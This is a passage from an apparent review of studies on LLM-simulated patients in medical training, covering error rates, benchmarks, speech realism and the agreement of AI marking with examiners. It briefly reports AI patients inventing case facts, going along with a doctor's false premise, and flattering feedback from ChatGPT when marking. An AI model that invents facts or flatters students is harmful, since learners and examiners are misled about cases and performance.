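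The researchers also scored the retrieved information before the Rewrite Agent turned it into speech. They measured the effect of rewriting separately by giving the patient 32 personalities, each combining high or low levels of five traits, such as extraversion. The median loss of information was 2%, and the worst was 5.88%. If these losses are unrelated to the retrieval errors, a student would hear the right answer about 92% of the time.

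Yu and colleagues then reworded each question three ways. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but accuracy on medical history did (P = .006). Students word questions differently, so in an exam one candidate could learn about an earlier heart attack and another could miss it because of their phrasing. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* uses a tougher test, which puts reworded questions to the simulated patient at four points in a conversation, then checks the answers against each other and against the patient's record.

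Accuracy fell most on unfamiliar material, to 81.04% on 40 oncology notes about breast and pancreatic cancer. The team describes this as comparable to the original performance, but the error rate more than tripled, from about 6% to 19%. They attribute the fall to the specialised language and complexity of the notes. A school that wants to use its own cases in such a system should therefore test it on those cases.

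Accuracy also depended on the model. With all the agents in place, GPT-3.5 answered 55.49% of questions correctly because it wrote poor database queries, while Claude 4 Opus reached 90.80% and GPT-4o 89.02%. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than these two, but its lead is uncertain. Most of the other models' percentages fit a test of about 173 questions, a third of the full set, so they probably did not answer the same questions as GPT-4 Turbo.

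The records contained answers to all 524 questions used to test AIPatient. The test can therefore detect contradictions and omissions, but it can't show how the patient responds when the record has no answer. It also can't show that the third design is better than a good case file in a prompt, because the version without the graph also lacked the agents, and a discharge summary is a poor script for a patient. Studies of ordinary interviews give a better idea of how the simpler designs perform.

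### Error counts from 2023 to 2026

In one of the earliest tests, reported in a 2023 journal letter, GPT-3.5 answered 11 to 15 questions on each of ten cases. Five senior physicians scored the accuracy of the answers out of ten. Two cases scored 10, six scored 9 and two scored 8. ChatGPT worked without a prepared medical record, which the letter describes as an advantage. The physicians could therefore judge whether the answers suited the illness, but not whether they matched a case record.

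Holderried and colleagues did have a case file. In their study, 28 students at Tübingen in Germany interviewed Wunderlich and produced 826 pairs of questions and answers. When the file explicitly covered the question, 94.4% of the answers used what it said, and only 1.2% were invented. When the file didn't cover the question, 56.4% were invented. (Li and Lutfi's review lists the 94.4% as "information coverage", but it shows how often the chatbot used the file, not how much of the file the students heard.)

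Raters found 97.9% of the answers medically plausible. Of the 140 answers that relied on invented details, 11 were implausible, compared with two of the 578 taken directly from the case file. Many of the faulty answers were ones an ideal patient would give. For example, the patient, Wunderlich, has been overweight for years but claimed to eat a balanced diet. In one answer, the chatbot dropped the role and explained that it was a language AI.

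The researchers responded as an SP trainer would, by writing more of the script. They reviewed 301 questions that the file had not fully covered and decided that nearly half called for more detail or a new entry, for example on diet, exercise and foreign travel. The other questions did not matter to the case.

By 2025 the counts were lower, but teams were also counting differently. In an Australian study by Trewren and colleagues, four trainee anaesthetists asked GPT-4o 547 questions about five cases, and 99.3% of the answers were appropriate. Trewren and colleagues reported no hallucinations, although 79 answers (14.4%) contained information not in the case. They had encouraged the model to fill in such details, and the two reviewers judged every addition medically reasonable.

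Some of those additions look less harmless to a teacher. In the case about controlling blood glucose around surgery, the patient said it took 30 units of one insulin at night and eight units of another with meals, although the case gave no doses. Both doses are believable, but they matter to a student planning that patient's insulin, and another student might hear different ones. The reviewers also accepted a patient who denied having any dental crowns when the physical examination section listed one, because real patients forget dental work. However, the model had not seen that section, so it was guessing, not portraying a forgetful patient.

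Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, counted errors more strictly. They turned recorded practice interviews about breathing problems into case files and gave each file to GPT-4o. Two experts coded 1,094 exchanges from 21 of the resulting conversations. Invented or false statements averaged 2.8%, omissions 0.31% and needless repetitions 0.26%. The experts agreed well on the inventions (ICC 0.81). The questions came word for word from the original interviews, so no student was reacting to the AI patient's answers. They also instructed the model to make up an answer wherever the original interview gave no information, so some answers the experts marked as invented may have been the model following instructions.

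*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) separates statements that contradict a patient's profile from those that the profile doesn't support. Its simulated patients talk to a chatbot that helps people choose antidepressants, not to students, but their answers must also match a profile. An automated judge labelled 96.6% of the 8,210 medical concepts they expressed as accurate, 1.1% as inaccurate and 2.3% as unsupported. The judge's reliability is a weak point, since its F1 score against human annotators was 0.58 on one kind of unsupported statement.

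In the same study, combative patients tended to distort facts from their profiles, while distracted patients with low health literacy tended to add details the profiles did not contain. AIPatient's 32 personalities had very little effect on its factual accuracy, perhaps because its Rewrite Agent receives facts that other agents have already looked up. A model that has to act angry and search its profile at the same time may be more likely to stray from the case.

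Some developers check the facts before the interview begins. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, one model writes a full life story from a psychiatric case, and a second compares it with the source and lists its facts. Experts found unsupported facts in one of 30 patients built this way, against two of 30 that used the raw case. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. *MentalHospital* (2026) instead gives its simulated psychiatric patients a memory that retrieves only the relevant parts of the record. With this memory, the patients supplied more of the relevant evidence, a larger share of what they disclosed was faithful to that evidence, and they invented less.

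An AI patient can also get every fact right but portray the illness as too severe, which the error counts above would not detect. In *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, experienced clinicians interviewed AI patients with set levels of depression and rated them on the MADRS, a 60-point scale. The clinicians' ratings differed from the set levels by 5.80 points on average and were usually too high. According to the paper, a gap this size could move a patient into another severity category.

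### EasyMED and the benchmark built around it

EasyMED, the system in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?* (2025), uses a simpler kind of retrieval. One agent sorts each question into one of 31 types, such as onset, allergies or family history. A second looks up the matching fact in the case and answers in character, and a third gives the student feedback afterwards. The sorting agent, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right type for 96.3% of 4,631 test questions. When it chooses the wrong type, the patient may answer a question the student did not ask. The prompt, much like the Canadian rule, forbids inventing facts that are missing from the case and suggests replies such as "No" or "I didn't really notice". A successor, *MedEasy* (2026), also holds back examination findings until the student carries out the examination.

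SPBench, a benchmark built to compare EasyMED with other systems, uses 58 cases from two Chinese training books for standardised patients. Each system receives the doctor's questions from the book in their original order. GPT-4o then rates the replies on eight criteria, with scores reported out of 100. The criteria include case consistency, which covers contradictions and invented details, and controlled disclosure, which covers revealing too much.

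| Patient | Case consistency | Controlled disclosure | Average of all eight criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.24 | 88.89 | 89.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.05 | 96.04 | 95.04 |
| EasyMED (uses Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.23 | 98.18 | 96.98 |
| Human SP | 96.47 | 98.53 | 97.33 |

EasyMED scores within half a point of the human reference, but a gap that small means little. The "human SP" scores are for textbook dialogues, which have presumably had some editing, rather than live performances. When two clinical experts checked 86 of GPT-4o's ratings, the experts' averages differed by about five points, and GPT-4o's average was lower than both. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with the experts' (r = 0.81), so the benchmark can probably separate good systems from bad ones, but it can't rank systems that differ by only a point or two.

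EasyMED is more usefully compared with plain Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is the same model without the other agents. The agents added about two points overall, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judge's original five-point scale, while changing the model from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro added more than five points overall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than prompting, partly because, they say, asking Gemini to reason step by step made it disclose too much. However, their table shows that controlled disclosure improved slightly with that prompt, from 96.04 to 96.63. On these figures, a school with a strong model and a careful prompt would gain only a little accuracy from a multi-agent system, although sorting the questions also makes it easier to tell students what they forgot to ask.

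### The Bern comparison of three models

*Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* (Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) compares models directly. The researchers' web tool, from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, can simulate a patient with any of five models. Four infectious disease physicians in Basel each held three short interviews, one with GPT-4, one with Claude 3 Opus and one with Grok 3, and rated the patients from 1 to 5 on seven criteria.

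The study found no significant differences between the models, but it was unlikely to detect any. Each model played a single case, so Grok's score could reflect the case as much as the model, and the physicians knew which model they were talking to. About four-fifths of the ratings were 4 or 5, and the physicians hardly agreed on which model was best. All three models scored well for a coherent set of symptoms, with averages between 4.25 and 4.75. They scored lower for realistic uncertainty and forgetfulness, where GPT-4 averaged 3.0.

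Coherence scores do not measure accuracy. A patient with pneumonia who gave a consistent but invented history would score highly, and the researchers did not check the answers against the case. They argue that an incomplete or wrong answer could even be realistic, since real patients forget things and sometimes mislead their doctors. That is true, and a good SP script may include a patient who hides his drinking. But the scriptwriter chooses that false answer, every student meets it, and the examiner knows about it. When a model gets a date wrong by accident, the student cannot discover the truth and the teacher may not know about the error.

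### What a small error rate means for a whole interview

Error rates per answer look reassuring because they are small, but a student asks many questions. If a patient gives a wrong answer with probability *e*, and errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one error in *n* answers is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If an AI patient answers 2% of questions incorrectly and its errors are independent, the chance that it answers all 40 questions in an interview correctly is 0.98^40, or about 0.45. About 55% of such interviews would therefore contain at least one error. The table applies the same calculation to error rates from the published studies.

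| Error rate per answer | Source of the rate | At least one error in 40 questions | At least one error in 80 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | Lowest hallucination rate in Li and Lutfi's review | 12% | 22% |
| 2% | Worked example | 55% | 80% |
| 2.8% | Inventions in the study by Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues | 68% | 90% |
| 5% | Highest rate that Li and Lutfi would allow | 87% | 98% |

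The last row shows that an AI patient could meet Li and Lutfi's proposed limit of 5% and still make something up in nearly nine interviews out of ten. An interview of 80 questions is not extreme, judging by the students who used Liu and colleagues' training system.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The model makes up an answer whenever someone asks about something missing from the case file, and it can repeat a mistake after reading its own earlier replies. If errors cluster, more interviews are free of them at the same average rate, but the faulty ones contain more errors each. This would not help an exam much. At a 2% error rate, 100 candidates who each ask 40 questions will still receive about 80 wrong answers in total, and some will lose marks for believing them.

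## How an AI patient talks compared with a trained human

An AI patient that gets every fact right may still not talk as a person would. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) compared how AI and human patients talk. The University of Texas at Dallas team, which had earlier counted GPT-4o's invented statements, had ten language models answer the questions that doctors had asked human patients in 21 role-played interviews about breathing problems.

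### The interviews and the models

The human patients in this comparison were resident doctors and senior medical students, not trained SPs. The interviews come from a public collection of 272, described in *A dataset of simulated patient-physician medical interviews* (Fareez, Parikh and colleagues, 2022). The residents and students played both the doctor and the patient over Microsoft Teams. Each patient chose an illness to portray, and the colleague playing the doctor did not know which. The patients were told to answer as real patients do, vaguely when a question was open and specifically when it was direct. These role-players had watched many SPs at work, but nobody had assessed them as SPs.

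In Dallas, annotators turned each interview into a case file. Each model then answered the doctors' 1,095 questions, about 52 per interview, in their original order. It worked from the case file, the last ten messages and a running summary that the software updated after every four questions. The researchers repeated this at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, and found very little difference. A school could therefore choose a low temperature, which makes a patient more repeatable, without making its speech less human on these measures.

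As in the earlier GPT-4o study, the doctor cannot react to what the AI patient says. In a sample interview that Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues published with that study, the doctor refers to a wheeze as if the patient had mentioned it, but the patient had reported only a cough, phlegm and shortness of breath. GPT-4o did not correct the doctor and said it noticed the wheeze mostly at night.

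### Meaning, and closeness to the question

To compare meanings, the researchers used embedding models, which turn a sentence into a long list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. "About a week" and "seven days or so" should end up close together. Cosine similarity then compares two lists:

cosine similarity = (h · y) ÷ (|h| × |y|)

Here *h* is the list of numbers for the human's answer and *y* is the list for the model's. The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the lists' size, so only their direction counts. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

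Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest in meaning to the role-players' answers, followed by GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, came last by a clear margin, and most of the other gaps were small. Since the annotators had written the case files from the role-players' answers, a good score mainly shows that a model uses its file. The main text lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the appendix has Gemini 3 Flash in its place, so it is unclear which one was tested.

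The same formula can also measure how closely an answer follows the question before it, if the doctor's question replaces the human's answer. Every AI patient's answers were closer to the question than the role-players' answers were. With BGE, a general-purpose embedding model, the role-players scored 0.597 and the AI patients between 0.665 and 0.730. With BioClinicalBERT, which was trained on clinical notes, the role-players scored 0.841 and the AI patients between 0.874 and 0.902.

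BioClinicalBERT gives high similarity scores even to texts with different meanings. A question paired with its own answer scores 0.841. In the earlier study, GPT-4o's answers and the humans' answers to the same questions averaged 0.871, which is only slightly higher.

The models may score high on closeness because they repeat the question. In the sample interview, nearly 20 of GPT-4o's answers begin "No, I haven't" and then repeat the symptom, as in "No, I haven't had any fevers or chills." A person would often just say "no". A trained SP might also stay closer to the question than these role-players did, because SPs using case files like the Canadian ones are instructed to answer only what the student has asked. The gap between AI patients and trained SPs could therefore be smaller than in the Dallas figures.

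### Length, vocabulary and grammar

The human role-players averaged 12.9 words a turn. GPT-4o averaged 11.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.2, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0, Llama 3.3 70B 38.9, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 41.3 and Mixtral 89.7. At 150 words a minute, 40 answers of 12.9 words take about three and a half minutes. Forty answers of 41.3 words take 11 minutes, which is the full length of a Canadian exam station and leaves the student no time to speak.

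GPT-4o's average answer length looks human, but the earlier study found that its answers varied less in length than a person's. GPT-4o tended to say more than the role-player when the role-player was brief, and less when the role-player talked for longer.

The researchers also measured vocabulary. In the earlier study's 44 interviews, the humans used 1,559 different words out of 30,371 in total, while GPT-4o used 1,660 out of 27,517. The share of different words always falls as a text gets longer, so researchers correct for length. One common version is

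corrected type-token ratio = V ÷ √(2N)

where *V* is the number of different words and *N* the total. It works out at 6.3 for the humans and 7.1 for GPT-4o. In the 2026 study the role-players had a less varied vocabulary than all ten models. People in conversation use the same few words again and again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the humans' rate of repetition, although its answers were longer than theirs.

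Software also labelled every word with one of 13 parts of speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash differed significantly from the role-players on six, GPT-4o on nine and the other models on 12 or 13. With more than a thousand answers per model, even small differences become statistically significant, so these counts are a poor measure of how large the differences were.

The difference is clearest in interjections, such as "oh", "um" and "yeah". The role-players used 1.12 a turn and the models between 0.48 and 0.96. Most of the models also talked for longer, so the gap per word is wider. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 0.89 interjections in 36 words, or about 2.5 per 100 words, against 8.7 for the role-players. Fareez and colleagues had also tidied the human transcripts. In their published example, "I I have had this cough" became "I have had this cough". The original speech was probably even less like the models'.

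| Measure | Role-players | Range across the ten models | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the question (BGE) | 0.597 | 0.665–0.730 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Closeness to the question (BioClinicalBERT) | 0.841 | 0.874–0.902 | Mixtral-8x7B |
| Words per turn | 12.9 | 11.8–89.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Interjections per turn | 1.12 | 0.48–0.96 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Parts of speech used at a different rate | – | 6–13 of 13 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
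| Difference in mix of emotions (0 = identical) | – | 0.090–0.249 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

No model was closest to the human on every measure. Mixtral had the most human score on one measure even though it talked nearly seven times as much as the human, so a single score is a poor basis for choosing a model. The study also had no second human play the same cases. Without knowing how much two people would differ from each other, it is hard to say which of the gaps between the models and the human matter.

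### Emotion

A small pretrained classifier labelled each answer with an emotion. It labelled 69.3% of the role-players' answers neutral, 13.5% disgust, 8.5% sadness and 2.6% fear. Averaged over the ten models, the AI patients' share of neutral answers was 18.3 percentage points lower, while their shares of fear and disgust were each 6.9 points higher and their share of sadness was 5.3 points higher. The classifier therefore labelled the AI patients' answers as fear more than three times as often as the humans'.

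The gap varied widely around that average. Both Claude models came within about half a point of the human share for sadness, while Mixtral was 16 points away for fear. Long answers contain more words that can affect the classifier's output, which may explain part of Mixtral's result, but GPT-4o gave the shortest answers and was still 22 points from the human share of neutral ones.

The classifier also analyses only text, so it misses the worry in a person's voice when the words are neutral. A text model can express worry only in words. Disgust may be common in both AI and human patients' transcripts simply because patients with chest infections talk about phlegm.

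*Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from China, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared models with patients at a gastroenterology clinic and found most of them too formal, too uniform and emotionally flat. Its reference set is closer to real life than the Dallas one, but only 150 of its 591 cases come from real patients. A language model wrote the others as variations, which people then checked. The two findings may be compatible, because real patients in a clinic probably show more emotion than medical students acting for colleagues, and a model can mention fear too often while always mentioning it in the same even tone.

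Neither finding shows whether an AI patient calms down when the doctor explains something well. According to *EmoPatient* (2026), a paper on palliative care training, developers of patient simulators have mostly worked on realism and consistency and have rarely made shifts in emotion a main aim.

### What consultants and patients noticed

The Dallas researchers did not check their measures against the opinions of clinicians, SP trainers or students. *AI-simulated clinical consultations* (Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2026), a study from Leeds, collected some such opinions, though on an older model, GPT-3.5. The model played both the doctor and the patient in four mock OSCE stations in paediatrics. Three consultants and three patient volunteers who help to run the exam then judged the written conversations.

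The judges agreed in 21 of 24 ratings that the AI patient expressed emotion well, and in 16 of 24 that it seemed authentic. The volunteers found it authentic in 10 of 12 ratings, and the consultants in 6 of 12. The two groups may mean different things by "authentic", since the volunteers have been patients and the consultants have examined hundreds of students.

Their written comments were more critical, noting that the AI patient echoed the doctor. When the doctor said it was good that a boy called Jack had been well since his viral infection, the father replied that it was a relief Jack had been doing well. Saggar and colleagues suspect the echoing was worse because a model also played the doctor. But the doctors' questions in the Dallas study came from humans, and every model still stuck closer to those questions than the role-players did, so the echoing doesn't depend on two models talking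 to each other.

The AI patient also disclosed information too readily. In a station about self-harm, the AI played a teenage girl who told the whole story, including her regret, in answer to the doctor's first gentle question. A real teenager would probably hesitate. The Chengdu study also found over-disclosure, but in this station getting the patient to open up is most of the student's task. The consultants added that the AI patient changed its mind more easily than real patients do.

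GPT-3.5 was prompted to use everyday language and filler words, and the judges complained that it overused colloquial expressions, which made the patient seem less concerned. Prompting a model to use filler words may therefore make its speech unnatural in a different way.

### What these habits could do to a student's practice

No students took part in the Dallas or Leeds studies, so the effect on their practice can only be inferred. The length of the answers probably matters most. A patient who answers a short question in 40 words has often answered the next two questions as well, so the student gets less practice in asking them. Answers of about equal length also hide the difference between open and closed questions. With a human, "Tell me about the cough" usually brings out more than "Is it a dry cough?", and students learn to use open questions because they work.

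An AI patient that always answers the question gives students no practice in steering a patient back to the subject or noticing that someone has avoided it. Hesitation is often the only sign of avoidance. Sandrine Thomas, the chef in the Canadian case file, is frightened of a relapse, and if she pauses before answering a question about drugs, the student could notice and slow down. If she instead says that she is frightened, the student gets no practice in noticing it.

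The AI patient changes its mind easily, which could mislead students. One of the Leeds stations concerned a mother who feared that the MMR vaccine causes autism. A student who wins her over with one good explanation may overestimate how good it was.

Some of these habits could suit beginners, because a clear, cooperative patient lets a first-year student concentrate on remembering what to ask. The habits become a problem when the student moves on to difficult conversations but still practises with the same kind of patient.

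### Whether people can tell the difference

The Dallas group had already tested whether people can spot an AI patient. Fifty psychology undergraduates each read 20 short dialogues, ten with human role-players and ten in which GPT-4o answered the same doctor's questions, and decided which patients were human. They recognised 81.2% of the human dialogues but only 42% of the AI ones. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues point out that 42% is below chance and say that this meets the classical criterion for the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human.

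The figures are less impressive taken together, because the students tended to say "human" whatever they read. They said it for 81% of the human dialogues and 58% of the AI ones, and about 62% of their answers were right, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Someone who called every dialogue human would get every AI one wrong, even if nothing in the dialogues had fooled them.

Half of the students also got a hint that a computer tends to be more formal, avoid "um" and "ah", repeat fewer words and sometimes give longer answers. Recognition of the AI dialogues was 32.2% without the hint and 51.7% with it. Students who practise with an AI patient every week would probably learn these signs without a hint. They also know from the start that the patient is a machine, so an inability to tell AI dialogues from human ones is weak evidence about the quality of the practice.

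Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with fewer judges in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*. They mixed recordings of students' practice OSCEs with dialogues in which models played both parts. Six people without medical training identified the source correctly in 14 of 24 judgements, about what guessing would produce. When two of them rated the same dialogue for naturalness, they hardly agreed (ICC 0.13).

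Bonzi and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rate the dialogues. It gave the recorded conversations 3.21 out of 5 for naturalness and scored three of the four models higher, including Claude Haiku 4.5 at 3.42. Its ratings had almost no relation to the human ones (r = 0.08). Bonzi and colleagues warn that an AI judge may score the tidy style of AI text higher than the hesitations of real speech. If so, a developer who uses an AI judge to make a patient sound more natural could make it sound less natural.

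Clinicians who held the conversations themselves have been more positive. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), clinicians rated the realism of spoken dialogue with depressed AI patients positively in 19 of 20 cases. One comment was that AI patients with severe symptoms gave unrealistically long answers, since people with severe depression often say very little.

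### Patients with a personality

Some developers try to make AI patients less alike by giving each a persona, a description of character and ability that goes into the prompt with the case. *PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses 37 personas for emergency department visits. Thirty-six of them combine one of six personalities, such as impatient, distrustful or overanxious, with one of three levels of language skill and one of two levels of memory. The other is a confused patient.

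Four general practitioners held 108 typed conversations with these patients, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and rated them 3.89 out of 4 on average. Because the doctors knew each persona before rating it, the score shows that the patient's behaviour fitted its label, but not that a doctor would have recognised distrust without the label. In a comparison of eight models scored by an AI judge, most portrayed impatience and distrust poorly. Kyung and colleagues suggest that safety training, which discourages hostile language, may be the reason.

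A high rating from doctors also doesn't guarantee human habits of speech. Llama 3.3 70B used three times as many words as the role-players in the Dallas study, though with a different prompt. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) reports that PatientSim's patients often gave enough detail for a diagnosis. Its researchers told the patients to be vaguer about where a symptom was, what it felt like, when it began, how long it lasted and what made it better or worse. Clinicians found these patients more realistic than the originals, which had scored 3.89.

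*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the same Llama model to play patients about to leave hospital, in order to test AI systems that explain discharge instructions, not to train students. A second model checked each reply, corrected small lapses of character and made the patient model redo replies with serious ones. Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of these patients and agreed in at least 91% of their ratings that the patient matched its education, health literacy, memory, personality and medical situation. Personality was the weakest, with 8% of ratings negative.

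The personalities changed how the conversations went. After each conversation, the researchers asked the simulated patient what it had learned about its care. With GPT-5.5 as the teacher, neutral patients scored 0.80 out of 1 and distrustful ones 0.53, mostly because distrustful patients could not restate their diagnosis. Students may well find distrustful patients harder to deal with too. But a model was acting out the distrust, so the scores don't measure how much a real distrustful patient would take in.

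Personas also don't seem to produce as much variety as real people. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients from 17 models with real people who had the same total score on a symptom questionnaire. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less, and on most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. They remained less varied than real respondents when given published personas, larger models or different prompts. Using symptom profiles from real people made them more varied, which suggests that a school will get more varied patients from real case records than from a longer list of personality types.

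## How closely automated marks agree with examiners' marks

Wang and colleagues in Chengdu knew the correct marks because they had written the interviews themselves. When real students interview an AI patient, nobody knows the correct mark, so researchers compare the model's mark with a clinician's. Agreement ranges from almost perfect to almost none, depending largely on what the marker has to judge. The two marks usually match on whether a student asked about allergies, but often differ on how well the student communicated.

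### The statistics, with five invented students

Suppose an examiner and a model each mark the same five students out of 100.

| Student | Examiner | Model | Examiner minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 64 | 6 |
| B | 75 | 73 | 2 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| D | 85 | 87 | −2 |
| E | 90 | 96 | −6 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the automated and examiners' marks, regardless of which is higher. Here it is (6 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 6) ÷ 5, or 3.2 marks. It resembles the SDP from the Chengdu study but is in marks, not percentages.

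The average difference is zero because the model's errors cancel out. The limits of agreement show how far apart the two marks for one student can be. They are the average difference plus and minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences. The standard deviation here is about 4.5, so the limits are −8.8 and 8.8. Five students are far too few for a real estimate, but on these figures the examiner's mark could be from 71 to 89 when the model's mark is 80.

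The table also shows that the model is too harsh on weak students and too generous to strong ones. This is proportional bias, or error that changes with the student's level. Researchers look for it by plotting the examiner's mark minus the model's against the average of the two marks for each student, then fitting a line. A flat line means no proportional bias. For these five students the slope is −0.44, so the difference falls by 4.4 marks for every ten-mark rise in the average.

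The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the real differences between students with all the variation in the marks:

ICC = variance between students ÷ (variance between students + variance between markers + leftover variance)

The ICC for the five students is 0.92. The usual convention, used in *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues, 2026), rates a value below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. The agreement therefore counts as excellent, although the model gave student A six marks too few.

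The ICC also depends on how widely the students' marks are spread. If the examiner had given them 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92, and the model had made exactly the same errors, the ICC would have been 0.54, because errors of that size make students with similar marks harder to tell apart.

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance mentioned earlier, suits yes-or-no decisions such as whether the student asked about smoking:

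kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two markers each credit half of 100 items and agree on 90, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if nearly every mark is the same. For example, an examiner and a model might mark 100 students on whether they asked about blood disorders, and each credit four students, with two in common. They agree on 96 students, but chance alone would give about 92, so kappa is only 0.48.

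### Ninety-two students at Peking Union

The Peking Union Medical College Hospital study by Gao and colleagues is a good test of these measures because it used real students, spoken interviews and examiners who did not see the AI's marks. The 92 fourth-year students had just finished seven weeks of history-taking training with one SP session a week. Each drew lots for a patient with fever, diarrhoea or a cough, and talked to the patient for up to 15 minutes.

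Unlike the Chengdu system, this one used different models for the patient and the marking. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5 played the patient, and DeepSeek-V3 did the marking. Alibaba's software converted speech to text and text to speech. Before the study, the team adjusted the marking prompt using 15 records from the previous year's students and checked it on another 30.

The model and the examiner each marked students out of 50 for information gathering, using about 40 checklist items, and out of 50 for communication, using ten criteria such as summarising and humanistic care. Ten teaching staff acted as examiners, each examining eight to ten students. They had a short introduction to the marking scheme but no practice in applying it to the same standard.

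| | Total (out of 100) | Information gathering (out of 50) | Communication (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Average difference, examiner minus AI | 1.26 | −0.38 | 1.29 |
| Limits of agreement | −4.95 to 7.48 | −5.52 to 4.77 | −1.69 to 4.28 |
| Slope of the differences | −0.55 | −0.10 | −0.94 |
| Unexplained variance due to examiners | 37% | 23% | 52% |

The mean absolute error for the total was 3.11 marks. This is limited evidence of agreement because the students were good and the examiners generous, which kept nearly everyone's marks close together. The examiners' median was 94 and the AI's was 93, and no examiner gave less than 84.

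According to the limits of agreement, when the AI gives a mark of 92, an examiner's mark would usually be between about 87 and 99. The real range is probably wider. Gao and colleagues call the limits "conditional", which seems to mean that they leave out differences in severity between examiners. Also, a mean absolute error of 3.11 would normally go with limits about 15 marks apart, not 12.

Giving every student the average mark would also produce a smaller average error than the AI's marking. The examiners' marks had a standard deviation of 3.4, so if they are normally distributed, this method would have a mean absolute error of about 0.8 standard deviations, or 2.7 marks, compared with the AI's 3.11.

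Comparing the AI with giving every student the examiners' average mark is a little unfair to the AI, since nobody knows that average in advance and identical marks don't show who did better. The AI's marks put the students in partly the same order as the examiners' marks (a rank correlation of 0.50). If the school rescaled the AI's marks to match the examiners' average and spread as well as possible, the error would fall to roughly 2.3 marks, only about 0.4 of a mark better than giving everyone the average.

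The AI and the examiners each gave 17 students more than 95, but only six students were in both groups, so a prize for scoring above 95 would mostly go to different people depending on who did the marking. The two sets of marks agree on whether a student scored above 95 for 70 of the 92 students (76%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.21.

Gao and colleagues' figures suggest that the AI marked weaker students relatively harshly, although their paper says it marked them relatively generously, as mentioned earlier beside the Chengdu results. The slope of −0.55 is for the examiner's mark minus the AI's, so the gap widens as marks fall. It is 1.26 marks for an average student and about four (1.26 + 5 × 0.55) for a student five marks below average. The AI's lowest mark was also 77, seven below the examiners' lowest. The written interpretation is probably a mistake. If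 so, the AI's error is less misleading for practice than ChatGPT's flattery in Chengdu, but in an exam it could fail students whom an examiner would pass.

Agreement was poorest for communication, partly because examiners' marks varied so little, with half of the students getting between 47 and 49 out of 50. DeepSeek-V3 also works from text, so it would have missed a kind or impatient tone of voice. Speech recognition could have caused further errors, especially with medical terms and fast speech, but the team didn't record how often it went wrong.

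Of the 92 students, 63 answered an anonymous survey about the system. They rated its convenience 4.1 out of 5 and their overall satisfaction 6.4 out of 10. They gave lower ratings when comparing it with SPs: 1.8 out of 5 for realism and 2.4 out of 5 for the value of its feedback. The team wrote the questionnaire for this study and had not validated it, but the students had spent seven weeks with SPs, so they had a recent basis for comparison.

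### How far examiners disagree with each other

Some of the disagreement between the AI and the examiners may come from differences among the examiners. Gao and colleagues estimate that 37% of the variance left after accounting for the case and the AI's mark came from some examiners being harsher than others (a variance of 3.05 between examiners, against 5.29 for the rest). One examiner gave a median of 87.2 and another gave 95, while the AI's medians for the same two groups of students were 91 and 93. The ICC between the AI and each individual examiner ranged from 0.57 to 0.93, higher than the overall 0.51, but these estimates are rough because each examiner marked so few students.

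Each student in the Peking Union study had only one examiner, so the study does not show how much two examiners would have differed over the same interview. Gao and colleagues suggest that an AI's marks should count as good enough if they differ from an examiner's by no more than another examiner's would, but their design could not test this.

Hirosawa and colleagues, at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan, had two clinicians mark the same 40 interviews. Twenty junior doctors each interviewed two patients, one played by a chatbot and one by a standardised patient, and then presented a diagnosis and plan. The clinicians read the transcripts and gave marks from 1 to 6 in six areas, including communication and management. The intraclass correlation between their marks was 0.14. They never gave the same overall mark, and were within one point of each other on only 47.5% of the transcripts. One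 clinician's marks were 1.12 points higher on average.

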